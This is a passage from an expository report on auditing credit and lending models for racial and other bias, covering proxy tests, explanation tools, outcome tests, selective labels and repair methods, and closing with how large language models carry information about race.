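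Sharma's test is also weaker when race is guessed, because guessing pulls each region's apparent group share toward the average. In his example, a region that is actually 95% one group appears to be 86%. He lowers the threshold to compensate, but this correction fails if the feature being tested was also used to guess race. So a lender that estimates race from addresses can't rely on the test for ZIP code, the best-known proxy.

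### Explanation tools

Lenders also use software to explain models that are too complicated to read. Two widely used tools are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's features, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of one application. Both assign credit only to the model's features, so for the invented lender they would correctly attribute the 12 points to neighborhood without showing that group was the reason.

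LIME alters the copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, warns that such explanations are evidence about a model, "not a transcript of it." *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on artificial data and found SHAP's results more stable.

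A stable explanation can still mislead an auditor if it is an average. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a study of HMDA data in which race appeared to have little influence overall but a great deal among applications for large loans.

A dishonest developer can also hide discrimination from SHAP and LIME. Both tools test a model on artificial applications, so the developer can build a model that detects these and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that this worked against both tools in experiments on income and reoffending, with little loss of accuracy.

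### The limits of exhaustive checks

Checking every combination of features soon becomes impractical. A file with 90 features has 4,005 pairs and 117,480 sets of three. At the usual 5% significance level, testing every pair would produce about 200 false alarms even if no feature were related to race. A stricter level would reduce false alarms but miss more weak proxies. Yeom and colleagues avoid testing combinations one at a time, but their method works only because a linear model sums its terms.

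Formal verification of neural networks has a similar problem. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every possible application, not just a sample. In the network for houses and condominiums, each of the two intermediate quantities is either zero or positive, so there are at most four patterns. Within each pattern the network is linear and easy to check. A network with 50 such quantities can have up to about a million billion patterns. Verifiers can rule out many at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially, so exhaustive proofs are practical only for small networks.

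Proving that a change of race never changes the decision is equivalent to running a flip test on every possible application. Any model without race as an input passes this test, even if it relies on proxies for race.

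## Why past decisions cannot be the yardstick

Besides searching a model for proxies, an auditor can check whether it makes more mistakes for one group than for others. This requires knowing the right answer for each applicant. A lender whose model was trained to copy its officers' decisions already has those decisions, but using them as the right answers would hide any bias the officers had, because a model that repeated the bias would be counted as correct.

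Suppose that 400 of the invented lender's 500 applicants in each group would repay a loan. In group A, the officers approve exactly those 400. In group B, they approve 300 of the 400 who would repay and deny the other 100, along with the 100 who would not. The approval rates are still 80% and 60%. One model copies every decision, and another approves exactly the applicants who would repay.

| Model | Right answer taken from | A wrongly denied | B wrongly denied | A wrongly approved | B wrongly approved |
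|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers | Officers' decisions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the officers | Repayment | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Approves all who would repay | Officers' decisions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Approves all who would repay | Repayment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In each row, the first two percentages are shares of the people who should have been approved, and the last two are shares of those who should have been denied. Measured against the officers' decisions, the copying model makes no errors for either group, and the fair model seems to favor B. The fair model's apparent mistakes are its approvals of 100 creditworthy people whom the officers turned down. These lower its measured accuracy to 90%, so the lender might conclude that fairness reduces accuracy. Measured against repayment, the fair model is 100% accurate and the copying model 90%. *Statistical and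 Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that treating historical data as the truth can lead to "a false claim of fairness."

Several standard fairness measures have this problem. Equality of opportunity compares how often a model approves deserving people in each group, and equalized odds also compares how often it approves undeserving ones. Both measures need the true answers, and *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving audits, calls access to them "a strong assumption." Demographic parity compares approval rates, so it doesn't need the true answers. It would reveal the 20-point gap here, but it would also flag a lender whose applicants from B really were riskier.

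Biased records can reverse the direction of a gap in error rates between groups. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyzes COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, using data in which the recorded outcome is re-arrest. Suppose White defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, but 12% of White defendants did so without being caught. The true gap in some error rates could then be the opposite of the measured one, depending on which defendants escaped arrest.

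Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels did considerably more harm to fairness than having too few people from the disadvantaged group in the training data. Unlike a lender, they had the original labels to test against.

### Testing borderline loans

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results, a method now known as the outcome test. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023) describes his mortgage example. If a bank earns more on its loans to Black borrowers than on those to White borrowers, it may have held Black applicants to a stricter standard and given up profitable business.

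The comparison has to be between borrowers the lender only just approved. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is at most 10%. Half of group A's borrowers have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 10%, so 6% default on average. In group B, a quarter have a risk of 2% and three quarters have a risk of 10%, so 8% default on average. Comparing these averages makes the lender look more lenient with group B, although it applied the same limit to everyone.

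Averages can also hide bias. Suppose the risk limit for B is only 8%, and half of B's borrowers have a default risk of 4% and the other half 8%. Then 6% of borrowers in each group default, but the lender denies people from B whom it would have approved if they were from A. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

Loan records don't show which borrowers were borderline. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem using data from a British lender whose first loans averaged £290 at an annual interest rate of 663%. Each branch assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. Foreign-born applicants saw only examiners of the same background, so the economists compared applicants of the same nationality at the same branch in the same month. Within these groups, assignment was close to random, but some examiners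 were much more lenient than others.

Suppose a strict examiner lends to 60% of applicants and a lenient one to 70%. Their applicants are alike on average, so any difference in profit comes from the extra 10%. If the strict examiner earns the lender £150 per applicant and the lenient one £170, the borderline borrowers are worth an average of £20 / 0.10 = £200 each. The economists made a more elaborate version of this calculation and compared the results between groups. They didn't need to know how rejected applicants would have repaid, because an applicant who gets no loan produces no profit.

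The data covered 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners. Moving from the strictest examiner to the most lenient raised an applicant's chance of taking out a loan by 36 percentage points. Borderline immigrant borrowers were worth £570 more (95% range roughly £230 to £910) than borderline native-born borrowers, who were worth £197. Borderline older borrowers were worth £348 more (roughly £28 to £668) than younger ones. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the examiners held immigrants and older people to a stricter standard. Comparing average borrowers gave gaps of only £102 and £88, and also suggested a bias against women that disappeared among borderline borrowers.

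Dobbie and colleagues blame the examiners' bonuses, which rose with the number of loans and fell with early defaults. Most of the lender's long-term profit came from customers who kept borrowing over the next year or two, and examiners got nothing for that. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run. When the economists repeated the test with early default as the outcome, they found no statistically significant gap for any group. They took this as evidence against prejudice, but this evidence is weaker than the result for profit. Borderline older borrowers defaulted 14 percentage points less often than younger ones, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

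The outcome a model is trained to predict therefore matters as much as the method. A model that copied these examiners would have learned to turn away profitable immigrants. The economists estimate that ranking borderline applicants by predicted long-term profit would have raised profit per applicant by about 61% and could have eliminated the bias. But the loans carried 663% interest, so profit is a doubtful measure of who should get one.

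Even perfect information about borderline borrowers may not settle whether a lender is biased. Canay and colleagues show that a test based on their outcomes is valid if the decision-maker compares each applicant's expected outcome with a cutoff. The cutoff may differ between groups, but not for other reasons hidden from the auditor. An examiner who made allowances for applicants in an emergency could break this condition. The test might then find bias where there was none, or against the wrong group, even if emergencies were equally common in both groups.

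The test also misses some illegal discrimination. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. An examiner who accurately used race to predict repayment would be unbiased by that definition, even though the law forbids using race this way.

### A platform that misjudged risk

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied an outcome test to a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and every variable in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and gender.

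This lender charges riskier borrowers more. If it estimates risk accurately and competes with other lenders, it should earn about the same return on every group, so an auditor can compare whole groups instead of borderline cases. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk justified. An auditor who looked only at interest rates would have had the opposite impression about race, because Black borrowers paid 20.2% on average and White borrowers 19.4%.

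The researchers considered other explanations. The platform deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, but this should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, because their target returns were among the highest. Another possibility was that these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but similar gaps remained in a simulation where everyone took the first loan they requested and were approved for.

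The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own model appears to have made the same errors, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

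Leaving race out of a model can make its predictions too high for one group and too low for another. Suppose 100 borrowers have identical files. Eighty belong to a group in which 10% of people with such files default, and 20 to a group in which 15% do. A model that doesn't use group membership predicts the average for everyone, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. This is 1 percentage point too high for the larger group and 4 too low for the smaller one. With group membership as an input, the model can predict 10% for the larger group and 15% for the smaller one.

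Adding race and gender to the reconstructed model corrected its errors for every group, but raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks borrowers, only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that checked only the AUC would hardly notice these errors. Switching to a model that uses race and gender, which would be illegal, would reduce approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and raise them by about 1.5 for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men.

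Data on group helped remove an unfair penalty on B at the invented lender, but the same kind of correction on the platform would make loans more expensive for Black borrowers. The effects differ because the invented lender's model learned from prejudiced decisions, whereas the platform's model seems to lack information related to repayment. Coots and colleagues suggest that the missing information could be about access to help from family and friends in a financial emergency, but they have no data on this.

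The study is strong evidence about the platform's pricing, but not about its rejections. If the platform had refused a random share of Black applicants and priced the remaining loans fairly, returns would have been the same in every group. Errors in estimating race may also have made the gaps look smaller than they were.

### Applicants who never got a loan

The invented lender could not complete the repayment rows of the table, because it would have repayment records only for the people it lent to. It lent to 400 people in A and 300 in B, and all of them repaid. An audit of these borrowers would find no mistakes in either group, because it would leave out the 100 creditworthy people in B whom the lender turned away.

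Real lenders may lack repayment outcomes for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Repayment is known only for the loans, which make up 14% of the total.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) tested the effect of evaluating models only on funded applicants. It used real loan applications with simulated funding decisions and defaults, so every applicant had a known outcome. Looking only at funded applicants made the gaps between groups seem smaller than they were for every method tested, and made some models look more accurate than they were.

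One remedy is to train a model on the people who got loans and use it to estimate whether the others would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses such estimates to calculate fairness measures for all applicants. The estimates are reliable only if funded and rejected applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. If officers also considered cash reserves that the file omits, the people they rejected will be riskier than funded applicants with the same recorded features. The two groups' records may also not be comparable. In the LendingClub data, the credit department may have reduced the amount listed for a loan, while a rejected application lists the full amount requested.

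Lenders can also look for evidence outside their own loan files. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) checked whether rejected mortgage applicants later fell behind on credit cards, car loans or home equity lines. More than 90% of all applicants in their sample had at least one other loan product. A lender whose examiners differ in strictness can also study the borrowers whom only the lenient ones approved, as Dobbie and colleagues did. This method provides no evidence about applicants whom every examiner would reject.

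The most direct remedy is for a lender to approve some applicants it would normally reject. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that banks could approve some applicants with relatively low scores "and see who pays," as some online lenders already do. If the lender chose these applicants at random, it would get an unbiased sample, but it would lose money on some loans and leave some borrowers with defaults on their records.

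### Less informative credit records

Credit records also predict repayment less well for some groups. Blattner and Nelson measured how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, ranked mortgage applicants by their risk of later default on other loans. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight in training narrowed the gap in accuracy much. The main cause was differences in people's credit records, such as the number of accounts and the length of the history, which explained about half of the gap.

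An uninformative record makes reliable borrowers hard to distinguish from unreliable ones. A lender may then deny creditworthy people in one group more often, even if its model contains no penalty for race or a proxy. A test of equal opportunity would detect this disparity, but searching the model's weights wouldn't reveal its cause. Using a simulation of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that the gaps in approval rates would shrink by about half if scores were equally precise for everyone.

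They conclude that better algorithms can't solve the problem. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic in *Credit Scores*. Their machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor-quality data better. Both findings can be true, since a better model may improve predictions for these groups without making them as accurate as predictions for everyone else. Closing the rest of the gap requires more informative records.

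### Unequal conditions behind repayment

Even a complete record of repayment would reflect people's circumstances. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had been at least 90 days late on a payment in the previous four years. The most common cause was unpaid household bills, such as phone and electricity. Income and wealth explained at most 10–35% of the differences in repayment between groups.

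Where people grew up mattered more. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the economists estimated that childhood environment accounts for more than half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. They have only suggestive evidence that childhood environment also helps explain the gap between Black and White borrowers.

A credit score can't simply be called fair or unfair. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind within four years, so the score underestimated Black people's risk. But an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* found that among people who later repaid equally well, Black people had started with lower scores. Raising Black people's scores would narrow that gap but widen the gap in missed payments among people with the same score. An auditor has to decide which gap matters more,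 and should say so before running the test.

The quality of the data on race can also affect whether a study finds bias. VantageScore's own 2022 study found no racial bias in the same score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding and traced it mainly to the use of ZIP codes to estimate race. When they used individual records instead, the disparity reappeared.

An audit based on repayment treats differences that began in childhood as ordinary credit risk, and changing a model's weights can't remove them. Past lending decisions can also affect today's repayment data. Blattner and Nelson point out that unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit records later. If the invented lender's officers unfairly denied people from B ten years ago, some of those people may have thin credit files today, and a model trained only on repayment would predict their risk less accurately.

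## Removing a proxy from a small model

A good repair removes the part of a weight that comes from discrimination and keeps the part that has a legitimate reason. The flood-risk example is a convenient test because both parts are known. The officers deducted 20 points from every applicant in group B, and flood risk justified a deduction of 5 points for everyone in South. A model without a column for group deducts 17 points for living in South, which puts B's average prediction 10.2 points below A's. A good repair should reduce that gap to 3 points, the amount that flood risk alone would produce.

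### Deleting columns

Deleting the protected attribute, which most lenders do first, produced the 17-point deduction. If the lender also deletes neighborhood, the model predicts 0.675 for everyone. This removes the gap, but the lender then treats a house on a flood plain like any other.

Deleting a proxy does little to narrow the gap between the groups if other features carry the same information. The ten-feature model from the earlier example had a gap of 17 points. If the lender deletes one feature and retrains the model, most of that feature's weight shifts to the other nine, and the gap is still 16.7 points.

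Most of the people who told Black and colleagues how they repaired models mainly used "drop-one" analysis, in which a lender removes one feature, retrains the model, compares it with the original, then repeats this for the next feature. One engineer called this an old-school method that no longer works, and a former regulator said that companies rarely go further. Separating developers from compliance staff makes repairs harder. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but couldn't see the analysis that had found the disparity, so they didn't know what to change.

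### Replacing part of a calculation with a constant

The software that Datta and colleagues built to find proxy use can also remove it. Once a person has judged an instance unacceptable, the repair works as follows:

1. List the offending sub-computation and the smaller ones inside it. If it is the condition of an if-then-else rule, add the branches that follow from it.
2. For each item on the list, find the constant that could replace it with the least loss of accuracy.
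3. Keep the replacements that bring either the offender's association with the group or its influence on the decision down to the auditor's limit.
4. Apply the one that leaves the model most accurate.
5. Search the model again, and repeat until no unacceptable proxy use remains.

The process always ends, because each replacement makes the model smaller. It doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how the developers trained it.

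The best part of a model to replace may not be the obvious one. The decision tree for the Adult data split on relationship status first, but the software left that split alone and replaced a later question about education in one of the branches. Relationship status then had much less influence on the decision, and the tree as a whole became less associated with gender. Datta and colleagues say the ideal solution would be to remove the information about gender from the relationship column. A lender could do this by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse."

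Replacing one of the ten features with a constant, without retraining, lowers the gap from 17 points to 15.3. Deleting the feature and retraining lowers it only to 16.7, because the remaining features take over the missing weight. But this repair only works on proxies the search finds, and the search can miss many weak proxies like these ten. In the flood-risk model, the search would find the weight on South, but replacing South with a constant would remove all 17 points, including the 5 that were justified.

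### Penalizing disparity during training

Training normally looks for the weights that minimize prediction error. A lender can change this goal so that disparity between groups also counts against a model:

quantity to minimize = prediction error + λ × disparity

The lender chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. Suppose prediction error is the average squared error, and disparity is the square of the gap between the groups' average predictions. For the flood-risk model, the result is

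weight on South = −0.17 / (1 + 1.44λ)

A λ of 1 gives a weight of −0.07, and a λ of 5 gives −0.02. A λ of about 1.67 gives the correct weight of −0.05, but the lender couldn't determine that value from the officers' decisions. Flood risk and prejudice both add to the gap, so the penalty shrinks both effects together.

### Averaging over the protected attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that can separate the two. It seems backward at first, because the lender trains the model with the protected attribute included. For the flood-risk example, this gives

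predicted approval = 0.80 − 0.20 × (1 if the applicant belongs to B) − 0.05 × (1 if the applicant lives in South)

The lender then ignores each applicant's actual group. It calculates what the model would predict if the applicant belonged to A and if the applicant belonged to B, and averages the two predictions according to each group's share of all applicants, here one half:

North: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70

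South: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.65

The repaired model is therefore

predicted approval = 0.70 − 0.05 × (1 if the applicant lives in South)

The model no longer reproduces the officers' bias but still accounts for flood risk, which explains the entire 3-point gap between the groups. Two people with the same file get the same score whatever their group. The method works because the weight on the group column captures the officers' penalty during training, which keeps that penalty out of the weight on neighborhood.

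Averaging over the group column fails if the officers penalized South itself. The column then gets a weight of zero, so averaging changes nothing and the 12-point gap between A and B remains. Averaging also fails if the officers guessed group from surnames and the table has a column for those surnames. If the table lacks that column, the weight on group includes the penalty, and averaging removes it.

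Averaging can also remove too much. If B's applicants were approved less often because they had smaller cash reserves, and the table had no column for reserves, the weight on group would reflect a legitimate difference, and averaging would remove it.

### Taking the most favorable prediction

Tenev proposed a variation in which the lender again trains with the protected attribute and calculates a prediction for each group, but uses the highest prediction instead of averaging them. In the flood-risk example, this gives 0.80 − 0.05 for South. Every score is 10 points higher than with averaging, but the ranking is the same, so a lender that approves a fixed number of people would approve the same people either way.

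The two methods differ when a feature matters more for one group than for another. In Tenev's mortgage data, Hispanic applicants had a higher denial rate overall. But among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others. Tenev suggests that heavily indebted applicants from a minority group might have compensating strengths that the data don't record, such as stable employment. Hispanic applicants made up only 7.2% of the sample, so averaging the two rates by group size gives 79.6%, almost the same as the rate for others. The most favorable prediction would use the 75% rate for everyone.

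This method favors approval, which can hurt applicants who would struggle to repay. It also becomes useless when there are many values to choose from. If a lender took the most favorable prediction over every combination of ethnicity and county, it would probably approve everyone.

### Training on repayment instead

A lender can also train the model on repayment instead of its officers' decisions. In the invented example, the officers' prejudice was unrelated to who would repay. A model trained on complete repayment records would therefore deduct points for South only to the extent that floods make borrowers default. But the lender has repayment records only for people its officers approved. Tenev thinks his repairs might also help with repayment models, but leaves that for later work.

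### Tenev's test on mortgage data

To compare repairs, a researcher needs to know what the decisions would have been without bias. Tenev added bias to real decisions so that the originals could serve as that baseline. He used 2,067,993 applications from the 2018 HMDA data, all for conventional 30-year loans to buy a home. He randomly changed approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials until their denial rate was about double the original 9.5%, and left everyone else's decisions unchanged.

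He then trained XGBoost models on the altered decisions and checked how well each repair recovered the original ones. For averaging, he drew an ethnicity at random from the population 500 times for each applicant and averaged the 500 predictions. For the penalty, he used FairXGBoost with a weight of 0.2 on reducing the association between predictions and ethnicity. He set each model's cutoff to deny 7.2% of all applicants, the same share as in the altered data.

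| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied | AUC for the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Decisions with added denials | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| Ethnicity dropped | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Averaging over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favorable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Penalty on disparity | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |

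Dropping ethnicity removed only a small part of the added bias. Averaging the predictions and using the most favorable one each removed more than half. These two methods gave almost identical results because the added denials left few cases where being Hispanic helped an applicant. For 97% of Hispanic applicants, the most favorable prediction was the one for non-Hispanic applicants. That share was 82% when Tenev trained the model on the original decisions.

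These two methods did not get back to 9.5% partly because of the cutoff. The lenders had originally denied 6.5% of all applicants, but each model had to deny 7.2%. Some of the extra denials went to non-Hispanic applicants, whose denial rate rose from 6.2% to 6.7%.

The penalty came closest to the original Hispanic denial rate, but did so by making the model worse at distinguishing between applicants. Of all the methods, it identified the fewest people lenders had really denied and denied the most non-Hispanic people lenders had approved. A smaller weight might have reduced accuracy less. Tenev calls his choice of 0.2 somewhat arbitrary, and a real lender could not tune the weight against the unbiased decisions because it wouldn't have them.

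The first three models had nearly the same AUC, even though one denied Hispanic applicants much more often. A lender that compared only AUC would have no reason to choose a repair. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 0.784 and 0.785 means little.

In a second experiment, he added the same number of denials by location, turning down applicants in the census tracts with the highest proportions of Hispanic residents, whatever the applicants' ethnicity. The most favorable prediction now left in place two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of the added denials of other applicants. Changing an applicant's ethnicity in the model made little difference, because applicants of every ethnicity had been turned down in those tracts.

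Averaging did much better, but only because Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. He knew that the bias followed location because he had introduced the bias himself. A lender would first have to suspect that link, and averaging over county would remove any legitimate information that county provides, just as the invented lender would lose flood risk if it averaged over neighborhood.

Both experiments simplify how people discriminate. In the first, a Hispanic applicant with excellent finances was as likely to be turned down unfairly as one who barely qualified. Real loan officers may discriminate mainly in borderline cases, where unfair denials would be harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

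### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Some features, such as length of credit history, reveal a protected attribute only at certain values, so a lender could cap credit history at, say, 15 years. Sharma's employer, Upstart, has such a policy for features that could predict whether someone is 62 or older. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) recommended stricter caps for the company's less traditional variables. The law firm had found that some features were likely to predict that someone was in this age group, but it had found no evidence that they helped predict repayment mainly for that reason.

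Sharma generalizes the idea with a "feature adjuster." This is a second model, either a small neural network or a tree ensemble, that calculates a correction for each applicant:

adjusted feature = original feature + correction based on the applicant's other features

He trains the adjuster to minimize the group's share of applicants in the feature's most revealing region, which is what his proxy test measures. He also trains it to minimize the size of its corrections, so that the feature keeps as much of its original meaning as possible. Training requires data on applicants' groups, but using the adjuster afterward does not. The lending model receives the adjusted feature in place of the original.

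On artificial data, every feature that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. In the most extreme case, the group's share of the most revealing region fell from 95% to 40% with the neural network and to 27% with the tree ensemble. Flagged features that were strong predictors had raised the lending model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. After adjustment, they kept 68–88% of that gain with the neural network and 79–90% with the tree ensemble. With weaker predictors, the results varied too much to show a pattern.

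He also tried the method on census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for people whose race was recorded as "some other race," because they made up 29% of those without a high school diploma but only about 12% of everyone. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At three settings of the neural network that noticeably reduced the group's share, the adjusted feature kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion lost. Adding random noise until the feature revealed equally little about who was in the group kept almost none of that accuracy.

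The adjuster hides less than these results suggest. Suppose it subtracts 12 years from someone's 30-year credit history because of their income and debts. The lending model also has the income and debts, so it could learn to compute the same correction and add the 12 years back. The adjusted feature reveals less by itself, but together with the other features it contains the same information as before. A simple lending model might not learn to undo the correction, but a flexible one could, which may partly explain why the method preserves so much accuracy. A cap does remove information from the column, because a 16-year history and a 30-year one get the same value.

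Sharma acknowledges that features that each pass his test can still reveal the group when combined. He leaves such combinations alone because they may be essential for predicting creditworthiness when creditworthiness differs between groups, and he relies on tests for disparate impact to limit the harm. If each feature in the ten-feature example passed the test, an adjuster would have nothing to change, and the 17-point gap would remain.

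### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Instead of repairing one feature, a lender can train many models and look for a less discriminatory alternative, one that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity.

Such a search is possible because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, would all repay. One model wrongly denies 5 people from A and 15 from B, while another denies 10 from each. Both are 80% accurate, but the gap in approval rates is 20 points with the first model and zero with the second. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the least discriminatory model is difficult to find, but that with some effort a lender can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than its current model.

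Lenders differ widely in how hard they search for fairer models. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described developing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. At one firm, the compliance staff accepted the use of demographic data to compare finished models but wanted it kept separate from training. Another firm used an adversarial method, in which two neural networks are trained against each other, and an engineer there said it did far more than drop-one analysis. A model that helps one group may make things worse for another.

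In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of search, retraining the same model repeatedly. The results vary because training involves random choices, such as which records to use. They trained about 4 million models on three data sets, including HMDA data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the HMDA data, where it could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

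Critics of these searches object that a lender can never prove that it has looked long enough. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule based on

expected gain from one more model = chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The lender doesn't know either number, but the method uses the models already trained to calculate an upper limit on the expected gain from training another. The lender stops when this limit is lower than the cost of training another model divided by the value it places on each percentage point of reduction in the disparity. For example, if a model costs $10 to train and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000, it can stop once the limit is below 0.001 points. It can then show the calculation to a court.

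In the experiments, most of the benefit came early. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training all 4 million would have cost about $165 in rented computing time, so cost is a weak objection for models this small. But each model was trained on only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike, leaving less to gain from retraining.

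A borrower who sues for discrimination has a harder task than the lender, because the borrower usually has to prove that a better model exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to do this. The borrower trains as few as seven small models and uses a formula to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that a model of the lender's size could achieve. If the lender's model falls well short of these, a better model probably exists. The borrower would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the lender's model and its training set. So far, the researchers have tested the formula only on artificial data.

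### How much accuracy a lender has to give up

The more serious dispute is about accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have described a valid alternative as "equally effective," "approximately equally effective" or one that serves the same purpose. According to Hays and colleagues, the Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs," but in 2023 it said that an alternative could still be valid if it added some cost.

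Many lenders accept almost no loss in predictive performance. A vendor told Black and colleagues that modelers would object to a change of 0.000001 in the AUC. Another interviewee found this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. In many firms, executives make the final choice and can keep the original model if they accept the legal risk.

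The best-documented disagreement involved Upstart, whose model predicts repayment of consumer loans. In 2020, Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center agreed to have Relman Colfax monitor the model. Relman Colfax found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, but its tests could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs. It also found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants', and it identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

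The monitor proposed a general rule for future versions. Because any measurement of a model's accuracy is uncertain, an alternative should count as accurate enough if its accuracy falls within the range expected of the current model. Upstart replied that this would compromise accuracy too much. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the two sides never agreed, and warns that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance may rarely or never adopt a fairer model. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce disparities in approvals, but the monitor did not validate this.

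The monitor is right that a difference smaller than the margin of error is poor evidence that an alternative is worse. But a small measured loss is more likely to be a real loss than a gain, and a lender that accepted such a loss with every update could eventually have a noticeably less accurate model. A limit on the total loss over several updates would address this without requiring equal accuracy each time.

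Any such tolerance is misleading for models trained to copy officers' decisions, because accuracy then means agreement with the officers. In the earlier example where 400 people in each group would repay, a model that approved exactly those people agreed with only 90% of the officers' decisions. A lender that allowed a loss of 1–2% would reject that model and keep the one that copied the officers' bias. Measuring accuracy by repayment avoids this problem, but the lender doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists in this situation. The test counts a model as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects.

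## How large language models carry information about race

Every repair for small models starts from a part that a person can identify, such as a column, a term in a sum or a rule in a decision tree. A large language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, has no such parts. To get a lending decision from one, a lender describes the application in ordinary language, asks whether to approve it and takes the answer the model rates as more likely.

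### From columns to text

The text given to a language model can include a loan officer's notes, a letter explaining a missed payment or the name of the applicant's college. The model has no separate weight for any of these. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, has about 12 billion weights in 48 layers, and every token of an application passes through the same layers. A lender can't remove neighborhood by dropping a column, because an address or the name of a local school may reveal it. The lender also can't average the model's predictions over a group column, because the text has no such column.

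The invented lender's model learned only from the officers' decisions, but a language model first learns from a vast collection of general text, which is a second source of bias. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) point out in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that this text probably includes prejudiced social media posts. Developers try to filter these out, but they can't always tell them from posts in which people describe their own experience. They then train the model to follow instructions and avoid biased answers, which helps but is not reliable. If a lender trained such a model further on its own past decisions, it would add its officers' bias to whatever bias the model had already picked up.

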